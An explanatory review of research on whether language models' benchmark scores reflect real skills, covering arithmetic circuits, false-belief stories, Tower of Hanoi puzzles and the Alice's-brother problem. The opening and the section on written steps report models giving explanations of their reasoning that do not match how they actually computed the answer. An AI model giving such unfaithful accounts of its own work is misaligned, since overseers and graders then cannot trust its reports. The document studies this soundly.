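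The number ending in 5 that is closest to the estimate of 92 is 95, so this method doesn't need to carry a 1 from the units to the tens. Choosing the closest number with the right last digit gives the right answer whenever the estimate is off by less than 5.

When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, its answer was that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. They found no sign of this procedure in its calculation. They suggest that the model learned to explain sums from explanations in its training text, separately from learning to do them. A grader reading the explanation would find a correct derivation and could not tell that the model had used another method.

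The feature for 6 and 9 also responds to text that does not look like arithmetic. In a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helps the model predict the year of publication, 1995, from the volume number and the year before the journal began. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This range of uses would be surprising if the model had only memorised sums in their usual written form.

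The diagrams behind these findings describe the model only approximately. According to *Circuit Tracing*, the companion methods paper, the diagrams trace a "replacement model", in which more interpretable components replace the original MLPs.

### Where the accounts agree and conflict

These descriptions overlap considerably. A neuron that responds to every number with remainder 2 after division by 5 responds to every fifth number, so it could be part of a circle with period 5. Rules about last digits correspond in the same way to a circle with period 10. Claude 3.5 Haiku's estimate resembles the range rules in Llama3-8B, and its path for last digits resembles Llama3-8B's rules for digit patterns.

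*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct link between neurons and circles. It identifies 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP, that account for most of the layer's contribution to addition. Switching them off reduced accuracy from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in the layer reduced it only to 86%. The 28 neurons form groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Within each group, the neurons' outputs add up to a vector that points to the sum's position on the corresponding circle.

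Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a plain-language account of the same work, uses the sum 6 + 8 as an example. The answer, 14, is at position 0 on the circle with period 2 and at position 4 on the circles with periods 5 and 10. These positions determine the last digit, but 4, 14 and 24 share all three, and only the larger circles can separate them. The small circles are still useful because positions on a large circle are imprecise. When Feucht and colleagues switched off just the two neurons with period 2, the model's predictions shifted towards neighbouring numbers that were odd instead of even, or vice versa.

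The neurons in each of these groups perform one calculation together, so the groups are more organised than the "bag" of unrelated rules that Nikankin and colleagues describe. They regard Fourier features as only part of the mechanism, because the models also use ranges and other kinds of rule.

They may also have labelled some neurons that do not help to calculate the answer. Their classifiers could already extract the answer at layer 16, so a neuron in layer 24 active for results between 150 and 180 could be responding to a result that earlier layers have worked out. If many of the later neurons do this, the bag of heuristics partly describes how the model turns a finished sum into a word. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe a separate stage for that conversion in GPT-J.

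None of the accounts is complete. To steer the model towards a chosen sum, Feucht and colleagues had to make the circles ten times their natural size, so something else in the network probably contributes to the answer. They also studied only one model and mostly one layer. According to *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), there is still no unified understanding of how language models do arithmetic.

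### Equations, code and word problems

Models often solve a problem in one form but not in another. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) gave three Llama models the same 2,520 multiplications as equations, Python code and word problems.

| Model | Equation | Python code | Word problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 21.0% | 73.3% | 48.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 65.0% | 90.3% | 49.0% |
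| Llama-3-8B | 75.4% | 96.9% | 65.3% |

The smallest model solved most of the multiplications written as code, so its 21% on equations greatly understates its ability to multiply. Naganna and colleagues found that many of the most important neurons were the same for equations, word problems and code. For problems that Llama-3-8B had solved as code or as a word problem but failed as an equation, they copied the activity of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected over 97% of the failed additions and subtractions and 80% to 85% of the failed multiplications. Copying the activity of randomly chosen neurons corrected almost none.

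The researchers conclude that the failures come from the state of a shared circuit rather than from the use of a different one. This is plausible, but the shared neurons help produce the answer, so copying their activity may simply copy the finished answer. The experiment shows that the rest of the network can still output the right number, but not why the neurons were in the wrong state.

The rules also varied more than the shared neurons suggest. On average, only 30.6% of the shared neurons received exactly the same kinds of label in all three forms. The share was 53.9% for addition and 23.5% for subtraction. Part of this variation could come from the 60% threshold, since a small change in a neuron's activity can add or remove a label.

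Feucht and colleagues found another case in which a wrong answer hides a working sub-skill. Asked which month comes six months after August, Llama-3.1-8B treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. It often fails on questions that count further ahead, such as twenty months after October. To check the addition, the researchers copied the relevant activity from such questions into an ordinary sum. When the model had answered the original question wrongly, it still gave the correct total in 63% of these tests (30 for October plus twenty months). The model could add the numbers but had trouble turning the total back into a month.

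### Whether the rules are a shortcut

The last digits of 226 and 68 determine the last digit of the result, and the column method uses them too. Changing them changes the right answer, so they are not an accidental cue like the photographer's tag on the horse pictures. Each rule is a heuristic because it leaves many possible answers or applies only to some problems, but together the rules use the information that the problem is supposed to test.

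The model is also not using a Clever Hans solution if the skill being tested is getting short sums right. Numbers from 0 to 300 allow 45,451 subtractions with no negative result, far more than the 3,200 important neurons, so the model cannot be using a separate neuron for each. However, its score does not show that it uses the column method or can add numbers of any length.

Nikankin and colleagues compare their finding with a 2024 analysis of a network that also relies on many local rules to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Each move must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and one the player already has on the board. The board has a fixed size, so a large enough set of rules can cover every position. Whole numbers have no upper limit, and Nikankin and colleagues argue that no heuristic is likely to cover all possible results.

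### Longer numbers and smaller tokens

Published scores for two of the older models suggest that accuracy depends strongly on the size of the numbers. GPT-J got 80.5% of additions right in Kantamneni and Tegmark's test, which used numbers up to 99, but only 23% in Nikankin and colleagues' test, which went up to 300. Pythia-6.9B got 77.2% and 30%. The two teams used different prompts, so the size of the numbers may not explain the whole difference. The Llama models got 97% or 98% in both tests, so a better model can handle the wider range.

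The method found in Claude 3.5 Haiku suggests one reason why longer numbers are harder to add. The estimate must be within 5 of the true sum, however large the sum. For a sum near 100, that allows an error of about 5%, but for a sum near 100,000 it allows only 0.005%. A model could avoid this problem by computing more digits exactly, but it would then need a way to handle the carries.

Circles also have a limited range. On a circle with period 100, the numbers 14 and 114 have the same position. When Feucht and colleagues copied activity from the question about August into an ordinary sum, the model sometimes answered 114 instead of 14. They suggest that the model never needs to represent hundreds when it reasons about months.

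None of these experiments tested numbers too long for one token. Llama3-8B splits numbers above 999 into several tokens, so it writes the answer in several steps, starting from the left. This makes carrying difficult, because the last digit of a number being added can change the first digit of the answer. For example, 4,999 + 5,000 is 9,999, but 4,999 + 5,001 is 10,000. The column method avoids this problem by starting from the right.

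Nikankin and colleagues' results apply to models that put several digits in one token. They point out that a model with a token for each digit might work differently, because human methods of arithmetic depend on separating a number into digits. All the models in these studies date from 2024 or earlier, so the results do not show how the strongest models of 2026 calculate.

### When the model writes out the steps

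Writing out the steps could make long additions much easier for a language model. If the model adds column by column, each step is a small sum that its heuristics handle well, and it can write down the carry instead of tracking it internally. It could then follow a general procedure on the page while still using heuristics for each step. The mechanism that Nikankin and colleagues describe is therefore not enough to show that a language model cannot add long numbers.

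This works only if the later steps depend on the earlier ones. *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models* (2025) summarises a 2025 study by Boye and Moell, which often found flawed logic in models' arithmetic even when the final answer was right. In such cases, the written steps cannot fully explain the answer.

Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, studied how this can happen. They trained small transformers on calculations with one written step, using arithmetic that wraps around at 97. In one example, 2 × 9 − 19 becomes 18 − 19, which gives 96. In some training examples, they replaced a number in the original expression or the written step with a random one. After training, they changed the written step and checked whether the final answer changed.

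When few of the written steps in the training data were wrong, the networks followed the written step. Above a certain error rate, they ignored it and calculated the answer directly from the original expression. Wang and colleagues attribute the preference for the written step to simplicity bias, which Shah and colleagues studied in image networks, because the step leaves one operation to perform instead of two. Here the bias favours the intended method until errors in the training data make the written step too unreliable. The text that large language models learn from also contains mistakes in written arithmetic, but experiments with three-layer networks cannot show whether these mistakes are common enough to have the same effect.

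## Puzzles and false-belief stories that models fail

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people know, want and believe. Psychologists often test it with a false-belief story, in which a character doesn't know something that the reader knows. In one well-known example, Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves the marble to a box. The psychologist then asks a child where Sally will look for the marble. The correct answer is the basket. A child who answers "the box" has reported where the marble is instead of where Sally thinks it is. Other stories use a misleading container, such as a crayon box full of sweets.

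Kosinski (2023), in *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, gave 40 such stories to several language models. A GPT-3 model from May 2020 solved about 40% of them, and one from January 2022 solved 70%, about the level of six-year-olds. In one story, a bag full of popcorn is labeled "chocolate", and Sam reads the label without seeing inside. GPT-3.5 filled in "popcorn" when a sentence described what Sam would find in the bag and "chocolate" when it described what she believed was in it. Kosinski suggested that theory of mind might have emerged as a by-product of learning to predict text.

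### Eight altered stories

Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, changed two of Kosinski's stories in ways that remove the reason for the false belief. One was the popcorn story. In the other, John puts a cat in a basket and goes to school, and Mark moves the cat to a box while John is away. The last column gives GPT-3.5's answer about the character's belief and the probability it assigned to that answer.

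| Change to the story | Answer the story supports | GPT-3.5's answer |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | Popcorn | Chocolate, 95% |
| Sam cannot read | Not chocolate | Chocolate, 98% |
| A friend has told Sam what is in the bag, and she believes him | Popcorn | Chocolate, 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Popcorn | Chocolate, 87% |
| The basket is now a glass chest and the box is clear plastic | Box | Chest, 94% |
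| The cat sits on the containers, and John looks around the room | Box | Basket, 97% |
| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | Box | Basket, 97% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | Box | Basket, 99% |

Some answers also depended on how Ullman asked. With the transparent bag, GPT-3.5 correctly completed "She loves eating" with "popcorn", at a probability of 58%. Ullman had first reported an error here too, but traced it to an accidental double space in the prompt, which made "chocolate" more likely.

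Ullman argues that failures like these should count for more than the average score. If a machine gets 100 small multiplications right but completely fails on 213 × 261, its average is above 99%, yet it has probably not learned a general method of multiplying. This argument is strongest when the failed item needs only the ability in question. The story with the cat on the box is less clear-cut because, as Ullman grants, GPT-3.5 may have failed to understand the scene or the word "on".

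### Better on the originals, worse on the variants

Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023), in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, turned Ullman's changes into a diagnostic set of 183 examples. In stories where someone moves an object, GPT-4 identified the character's belief correctly 97.5% of the time in Kosinski's original versions and 83.3% of the time when someone had told the character about the move. It did much worse on three other kinds of change, on which an older GPT-3 model did better.

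| Change to the story | GPT-3 (davinci-002) | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The question is about another person | 93.8% | 68.8% |
| The object is on the container, not in it | 71.4% | 0% |
| The containers are transparent | 66.7% | 0% |

Each percentage comes from few answers, because this part of the set has only 73 examples. Still, 0% on a question with two possible answers is well below chance, as was BERT's score on the HANS items that its heuristics get wrong. A model that always answered that the character expects the object in its old place would score 100% on the original stories and 0% on the last two kinds in the table. GPT-4 cannot have followed only this rule, because it usually changed its answer when someone had told the character about the move.

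*Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (Kosinski, 2023) revised its stories and added controls after criticism of its first version. Each of the 40 tasks now had one false-belief story, three closely matched stories in which the character's belief is true, and reversed versions of all four. A model answered two prompts about each story and solved a task only if it got all 16 right. GPT-3.5 solved 20% of the tasks and GPT-4 solved 75%.

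This test is strict because a model that answered each prompt correctly 98% of the time, independently of the others, would solve only about 72% of the tasks. Always answering that the character is wrong would solve none, so GPT-4's result is good evidence against the simplest shortcut. Kosinski again compared the result with that of six-year-olds, but those children had taken different tests in earlier studies.

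GPT-4's success on these controls and its 0% score on transparent containers may both be accurate. In one of Kosinski's controls, Sam "opens the bag and looks inside", so the text states that she sees the popcorn. In the altered stories, the model has to infer from the word "glass" or "transparent" that the character can see. The order of events may also matter. Ullman noticed that GPT-3.5 was especially likely to answer with the label when the character read it at the end of the story. In Kosinski's control where a helpful cousin calls after Sam has read the label, GPT-4 answered "popcorn" 99.6% of the time. When Sam looked inside before reading the label, the rate fell to 88.5%.

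### Are the altered stories fair?

Some of the altered stories have no clear answer. If Sam can't read and can't see inside the bag, she has no reason to believe it contains popcorn or chocolate. "Neither" would be a sensible reply, but Shapira and colleagues treat replies such as "none of the above" as not applicable. Ullman ends the story about Mark by saying that he and John "don't know what happened in the room when they were away". Mark moved the cat before he left, so he should know where it is, but a reader could take the sentence to mean he doesn't.

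Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that parts of their data may be ambiguous. One author wrote each altered example and another checked it, but this check does not show how ordinary readers would answer. Ullman gives no human scores for his stories either. People averaged only 76% on HANS, so a human comparison would be useful here too. Ambiguity is a weaker explanation when the story leaves little room for doubt, as when GPT-3.5 gave the wrong answer after Ullman had John look carefully around a room with transparent containers.

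At least four explanations fit the failures, and different experiments would separate them.

| Explanation | Experiment |
|---|---|
| The model has learned from many similar stories that the character is wrong | Use matched stories in which the character is right, as Kosinski did |
| The model does not infer that John can see through glass | Ask whether John can see the cat before asking what he believes |
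| The model treats every detail as important, as a cooperative reader might | Tell the model that some details may be irrelevant |
| The story is ambiguous | Give the same story to people |

Shapira and colleagues suggest the third explanation for models trained to follow instructions. They add that people rarely write down the obvious, so training data may contain little text stating that a character who sees a cat knows where it is.

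All of these scores come from models released in 2023 or earlier, so they do not show how models from 2025 and 2026 would do on altered stories. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a review, describes a 2024 study in which GPT-4 matched people on false-belief tasks and outperformed them on irony. It also warns that GPT-4's training data probably included the older tests. The same problem now applies to Ullman's stories. He had worried that publishing a set of variations would help later models pass without revealing what they had learned.

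### Four puzzles that grow

Researchers can avoid memorised test items by using puzzles with adjustable sizes, because they can make new ones with the same rules. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) used four such puzzles to test reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out long reasoning before they answer.

- In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a spare. Only the top disk of a stack can move, and a larger disk can never lie on a smaller one.
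- In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers in a row have to swap sides by sliding forward or jumping over one checker of the other colour.
- In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is present.
- In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

The models had to list their moves, and a simulator checked each one. Shojaee and colleagues ran each model 25 times on each puzzle at each size, and allowed up to 64,000 tokens of output. They compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its reasoning mode, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with its ordinary counterpart, DeepSeek-V3. The ordinary models did about as well as the reasoning models or better on small puzzles, but worse on medium ones. Beyond a certain size, both kinds scored close to zero.

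Near that size, the reasoning models also began to write less reasoning, although most were still far below the output limit. When given the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping, they still failed at about the same size. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed problem-solving skills that generalise.

### Why the Tower of Hanoi needs 2ⁿ − 1 moves

Let $M(n)$ be the smallest number of moves for $n$ disks. The largest disk can move only when nothing lies on it and its new peg is empty, so the other $n-1$ disks must all be on the remaining peg. Getting them there takes at least $M(n-1)$ moves. The largest disk then needs at least one move, and putting the others back on top of it takes at least another $M(n-1)$. Doing exactly this solves the puzzle, so

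$$M(n) = 2M(n-1) + 1, \qquad M(1) = 1$$

Adding 1 to both sides gives $M(n) + 1 = 2\,(M(n-1) + 1)$. $M(n) + 1$ starts at 2 and doubles with each new disk, so it equals $2^n$, and $M(n) = 2^n - 1$.

The table applies this to a model that has to write out every move, which *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) estimates takes 10 tokens per move. The last column assumes that the model gets each move right 99.9% of the time, independently of the others.

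| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list | Chance of a perfect list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 2% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 0.03% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | practically 0% |

Accuracy can therefore fall steeply within a few puzzle sizes even if the model's error rate per move stays constant.

### Limits on output length

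With 13 or more disks, the list of moves alone exceeds 64,000 tokens. The prompt also told the models to include a full list of moves whenever they explored a solution in their reasoning. If a model writes the list once in its reasoning and again in its answer, 12 disks also exceed the limit. Lawsen's objection is therefore right for the largest puzzles, and Shojaee and colleagues removed the puzzles with more than 12 disks from their revised paper.

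The output limit does not explain the failures on smaller puzzles. Lawsen's first draft assumed that a model had to write out the whole list of moves again after every move, which put the limit at six or seven disks, close to where the models began to fail. After readers pointed out that models do not do this, he corrected the limit to 12 or 13 disks and acknowledged that most models fail well before it.

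The position of the first wrong move is also evidence against a length limit as the cause of failure. In the revised paper, Shojaee and colleagues report that with eight disks, the first error typically came at about move 40 of 255. With ten disks, it came within about the first 100 of 1,023 moves. *BeyondBench* (2025) describes a seven-disk attempt by the small model Qwen3-4B. Its first 22 moves were correct, but the 23rd put disk 5 on top of disk 3. The model then made more illegal moves and declared the puzzle solved at move 63, which is the number of moves a six-disk puzzle takes. A seven-disk puzzle takes 127.

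### Puzzles with no solution

Lawsen also noticed that some of the River Crossing puzzles were impossible. Shojaee and colleagues used a boat for three people with four or more pairs. According to *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a puzzle with $N$ pairs and a boat for $k$ people has a solution only if

$$k \geq 4 \quad \text{or} \quad N \leq 2k - 1$$

With $k = 3$, this allows at most five pairs. The original experiment included larger puzzles and counted every answer to them as a failure, even if the answer was correctly that no solution existed.

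This objection was correct, and the revised paper keeps only puzzles with fewer than six pairs. The failures with three pairs remain. That puzzle uses a boat for two and can be solved in 11 crossings, which fit easily within the output limit. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but it failed at River Crossing with three pairs.

### Unable to solve the puzzle, or unwilling to write it out

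A model can also fail because it stops early. Lawsen cites a replication on Twitter in which a model broke off its list with "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". The scoring treated this the same as not knowing how to continue. A model that stopped this way would fail despite having the skill, and stopping early may also explain why the models wrote less reasoning about larger puzzles.

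To separate the two, Lawsen asked four models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. He reports very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, but says he ran too few trials for a firm result. A model could also pass this test by reproducing a program from memory, without being able to carry out its steps. Programs for the Tower of Hanoi are standard teaching examples, and Shojaee and colleagues think the models have probably seen them in training.

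Stopping early explains why a correct list of moves is incomplete, but not why a list has an illegal move near the beginning. Checking where and how each list first goes wrong would show how many failures are of each kind.

### Small errors that add up

Another explanation is that the models have the right procedure but sometimes make errors in carrying it out. Shojaee and colleagues tested one source of such errors, the random choice among likely next tokens, by running DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, which always selects the most likely token. The model then failed every eight-disk puzzle. With random choice, it solved 18.2% of them and failed completely only at nine disks. Randomness in the output was therefore not the cause. But a network can also rank a wrong token first, and temperature zero doesn't prevent that.

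*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) describes an experiment that keeps the puzzle at ten disks and varies the length of the answer by asking only for the first $c$ moves. The disks have shuffled labels, so a memorised solution does not help. As $c$ grew, accuracy fell in much the same way, and the fall fitted a formula in which many small errors accumulate. This supports the view that long answers fail because they give a model more chances to make a mistake, though a good fit does not rule out every other cause.

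Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with 10 disks but made its first error before move 50 with 12. This does not fit a constant error rate per move, which should not make the first error come earlier in a larger puzzle. The error rate may rise with the number of disks, or the difference may be noise from only 25 runs.

The types of error also differ between puzzles. *LEAD* (2026) distinguishes choosing a wrong move from choosing a right one and then updating the board incorrectly. Most of the errors OpenAI's o4-mini made in Tower of Hanoi were wrong choices, but most of its errors in Checker Jumping were wrong updates, often in long rows of same-coloured checkers. The disks are numbered and the checkers are not, so numbering the checkers would be a simple way to test whether copying identical symbols causes these errors.

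If errors on single moves are the main problem, catching them should make long solutions possible. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports that a system based on language models completed a Tower of Hanoi task of over a million steps without a mistake. Twenty disks take 1,048,575 moves. This shows that language models can produce long solutions as parts of a larger system, but not that a single model could list all the moves in one attempt.

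Claude 3.7 Sonnet fails River Crossing with three pairs too early for accumulated errors to be a good explanation. Even at 99% accuracy per move, a model would complete all 11 crossings about 90% of the time, but Claude's solutions stayed valid only until about move 4. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the web contains few examples of larger River Crossing puzzles, but the version with three pairs has the same structure as an old puzzle about three jealous husbands and their wives. If models solve the old wording but not the new one, familiarity matters. If they fail at both, the difficulty is more likely to be following the rule about who may be together.

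### How many sisters does Alice's brother have?

Larger puzzles are longer as well as harder, so it is difficult to interpret a model's failures on them. Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, kept length and difficulty the same. In their problem, Alice has $N$ brothers and $M$ sisters, and the model must work out how many sisters Alice's brother has. The answer is $M + 1$, because Alice is also his sister.

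The researchers used four pairs of numbers no larger than 7 and ran each model at least 30 times on each combination of number pair and prompt. Most ordinary language models were right less than 40% of the time. The best averages were 59% for GPT-4o, 51% for Claude 3 Opus and 48% for GPT-4.

These averages hide large differences between the versions. When Alice had four brothers and one sister, GPT-4 was right almost every time. When she had four sisters and one brother, it was almost always wrong. With 60 runs per version, the standard error of a success rate $p$ is

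$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{60}}$$

which is never more than about 6.5 percentage points, so chance cannot explain such a difference. The same pattern appeared when the prompt asked for careful thinking and when it allowed only a number as the answer. The four versions also differ in whether they mention brothers or sisters first, so the numbers may not be the only cause.

### Control questions that use the same operations

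To find out whether the models lacked a sub-skill, Nezhurina and colleagues kept the sentence about Alice's family and changed the question.

| Question | Right answer | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| How many brothers does Alice's sister have? | $N$ | Family relations |
| How many siblings does Alice have? | $N + M$ | Choosing and doing an addition |
| How many girls are there in total? | $M + 1$ | Counting Alice as a girl |

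Models that scored close to zero on the main problem did well on these questions, and the large differences between versions mostly disappeared. The models could therefore read the numbers, handle simple family relations, recognise that Alice is a girl and add one, but these skills did not predict whether they could solve the main problem.

None of the three controls tests whether the model can take the brother's point of view and include Alice among his sisters. A model that lacked only this ability would pass all three but should fail every version of the main problem, and GPT-4 solved one version almost perfectly. More likely, GPT-4 could take this step but did so unreliably, much as the bird classifiers had features for the birds but used them well only after their last layer was retrained. A control such as "Is Alice one of her brother's sisters?" would test this step directly.

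The differences between versions also remained when the researchers ruled out a possible ambiguity in the problem. Alice and her brother might not have the same parents, so the researchers wrote a version about male and female friends, with an extra sentence to remove any doubt. Running a model several times and taking its most common answer would not help either, because on the difficult versions that answer was wrong.

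### Reasoning models and leaked problems

Reasoning models did better on average, but many still had scores that varied widely between versions of the problem. The table compares the friends problem with two standard benchmarks, AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science).

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | Friends problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 64.7% | 60.1% | 69.8% |
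| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8% | 71.5% | 58.8% |
| o1-mini | 63.6% | 60.0% | 52.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Llama-70B | 70.0% | 65.2% | 53.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-32B | 72.6% | 62.1% | 0.3% |

Lack of ability is an unlikely explanation for the last row, because much smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning in the same way scored 10.7% and 15.0%. The 32B model probably misread the problem in the same way nearly every time. OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini averaged above 70% on the friends problem and two harder ones, and their scores varied little between versions, although the paper's introduction lists o3-mini among the models with strong variation. The study included no models released after 2025.

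A model may also score well on the original problem because it was trained on it. Nezhurina and colleagues published the problem in May 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released the following month, solved nearly all versions, including one with Bob in place of Alice, but did badly on a new problem that involved both Alice and Bob. To see whether leaked problems could produce this pattern, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on examples of the original. Its score rose from near zero to near 100% on most versions, but remained poor on the problem with both names. Leakage could therefore explain Claude's results, though the experiment doesn't show that Claude had seen the problem in training.

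## What a pass or a failure shows about a sub-skill

Hans answered sums correctly in front of crowds even though he could not count. GPT-4 could add one and knew that Alice was a girl, but it almost always failed some versions of the problem that asks how many sisters Alice's brother has. The table lists these two cases with the others.

| Test | Presumed skill | What the horse or model used, or why it failed | How researchers found out | Newer models |
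|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums for Hans | Arithmetic | The questioner's head movements | Blinders, then deliberate movements | Does not apply |
| Horse photographs | Recognising horses | In part, a source tag | Heat maps, then cutting out and pasting the tag | A neural network of the same period used the horse and rider |
| HANS sentence pairs | Grasping sentence structure | Word overlap | Pairs on which the overlap rule is wrong | BERT still did so in 2026; no results for the strongest models |
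| Cat with elephant skin | Recognising shape | Local details, including texture | Conflicting images, shuffled pieces | Less so after training on images with text |
| Pneumonia X-rays | Seeing signs of disease | In part, the hospital's pneumonia rate | Changing how cases were split between hospitals | COVID-19 detectors of 2020 had similar shortcuts |
| Questions about medical images | Reading the image | Wording and background knowledge | Leaving out the image | Leading models of 2025 kept most of their accuracy |
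| Multiple-choice exams | Answering the question | Comparing the options, often with real knowledge | Leaving out the question | GPT-5 still beat chance |
| Short sums | A general method of adding | Many rules about ranges and digits | Swapping and switching off neurons | No results for models after 2024 |
| False-belief stories | Working out what others believe | Perhaps an expectation that the character is wrong | Altered stories | No results for models after 2023 |
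| Tower of Hanoi | Planning | Wrong moves, and output limits on large puzzles | Locating the first wrong move | No results for the strongest models of 2026 |
| Alice's brother | Simple family reasoning | Probably one unreliable step | Control questions, different numbers | Some reasoning models of 2024 and 2025 did well |

### Accidental cues, partial cues and unexpected methods

The photographer's tag is associated with horses in only one collection of pictures, so any part of the score that came from the tag is no evidence that the classifier recognises horses.

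Texture, by contrast, is real evidence of what an animal is. A person who saw only a patch of grey, wrinkled skin through a fence would be right to guess "elephant". A network that relies on texture will go wrong mainly when texture and shape disagree, which is rare outside a laboratory. Its score supports the claim that it can name animals in ordinary photographs, but not that it recognises their shapes.

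Llama3-8B's rules for short sums use the digits that determine the answer, so there is no accidental cue to remove. Its score is therefore good evidence that it can do short sums, but not that it can do longer ones.

A model can also have both the skill and a shortcut. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a language-model agent that could search the web or run Python code, rewarding it for correct answers to 500 factual questions and 500 mathematics problems. In one version of the training, every factual question carried a label that looked like a web-index entry. When the researchers later put this label on school mathematics problems, the agent's rate of web searches rose from 0.9% to 40.1%. Its accuracy hardly changed (84.4% without the label and 83.0% with it), so a test that scored only the answers would not have revealed the shortcut.

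When Yang and colleagues put labels suggesting code on the mathematics problems during training, the agent developed little or no comparable habit of running Python on factual questions. The agent had improved at factual questions during training but not at mathematics, and it formed shortcuts only for the tool it had learned to use well. The label's meaning also mattered. When the researchers put the code labels on the factual questions instead, the labels raised the search rate by at most 3.5 points. The experiment was small and artificial, but it shows that finding a shortcut does not prove that the skill is missing.

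### Performance and competence

Linguists and psychologists distinguish performance, what a system does on a test, from competence, what it can do. A native English speaker who once says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim". The psychologist Firestone argued in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020) that researchers almost never apply this distinction when they compare people with machines.

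Psychologists who study infants and animals routinely try to remove obstacles unrelated to the ability they are testing. Babies drop their toys as if they did not know that things fall, but they may just have poor control of their hands. Researchers therefore showed them puppet shows, which they could watch without moving, and the babies stared longer at objects that floated without support. Researchers also taught sign language to a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, because chimpanzees may lack the vocal tract for English. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. His failure is better evidence than a failure to speak English would have been, because signing removed an obvious obstacle.

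Firestone applies the same reasoning to image networks. Some networks confidently label a meaningless pattern of stripes "crossword puzzle", which no person would do unprompted. But the networks have to choose from a fixed list of labels. When people had to choose from such labels too, they agreed with the networks more often than chance would predict. Other failures are harder to attribute to the test. Nine convolutional networks did little or no better than guessing when judging whether two abstract shapes were the same, although they could learn to judge whether one shape enclosed another. People and networks had the same two answers to choose from, and Firestone concludes that this difference between them is probably deep.

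His reading of the texture results is less convincing. He argues that convolutional networks could classify by shape all along, because they did so after training on stylised images. But that training produced a different network, so it shows that the design can learn to rely more on shape, not that the network trained on ordinary photographs could already classify by shape. The later tests with rearranged animal pictures also count against his reading, since stylised training hardly improved recognition of whole shapes.

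### Two opposite errors

*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) names two assumptions that lead people to underrate language models. The first, "auxiliary oversight", is that a failure on a test always means the model lacks the skill. The second, "mechanistic chauvinism", is that a model's solution cannot be general if it differs from the human one.

They describe three kinds of obstacle that can make a capable model fail:

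- The test may demand something extra. A model may be asked which is the better sentence, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", and to reply with 1 or 2. Models often do better when researchers skip the question and compare the probabilities that the model gives to the two sentences.
- The model may have too little computation. One experimental model can repeat its internal calculation as often as researchers allow. It had to complete a sentence about mason jars that were too small because something was too big. With a few repetitions it preferred "jars", and with more it preferred the right answer, "glow sticks".
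- Another process may interfere. In a small network trained on modular addition, a general method had already formed while memorised answers were still lowering the score on new sums.

But nearly any failure can be excused in this way, as von Osten excused his horse. Millière and Rathkopf therefore ask whether a failure comes from the parts of the system that explain its successes or from somewhere else. This can be hard to settle. Language models did well on letter puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?", but worse when the researchers shuffled the alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell took this as a sign that the models lack general analogical reasoning. Webb and colleagues replied that a shuffled alphabet requires counting positions, which the models did badly without a program to help them. They disagree about whether counting is part of the skill or an obstacle to showing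 it. An experiment can help by supplying the counts and leaving the analogy to the model.

The comparison with people can also be unfair when it scores a machine against an inflated picture of human ability, which *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* calls "anthropofabulation". On HANS, for example, ordinary people also got many items wrong.

Millière and Rathkopf hold that an unfamiliar method counts as competence if it is general and flexible. A general procedure for addition would count however strange it looked, but a giant table of memorised sums would not, because it would fail on any sum outside the table.

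Teachers know from experience that a pupil who can add three-digit numbers in columns can usually add five-digit ones, so a short test supports a broad conclusion about the pupil. Nobody has comparable experience with a model that adds by estimating a range and matching the last digit. This method may fail under conditions that would not trouble a person, and testers may not think to try them.

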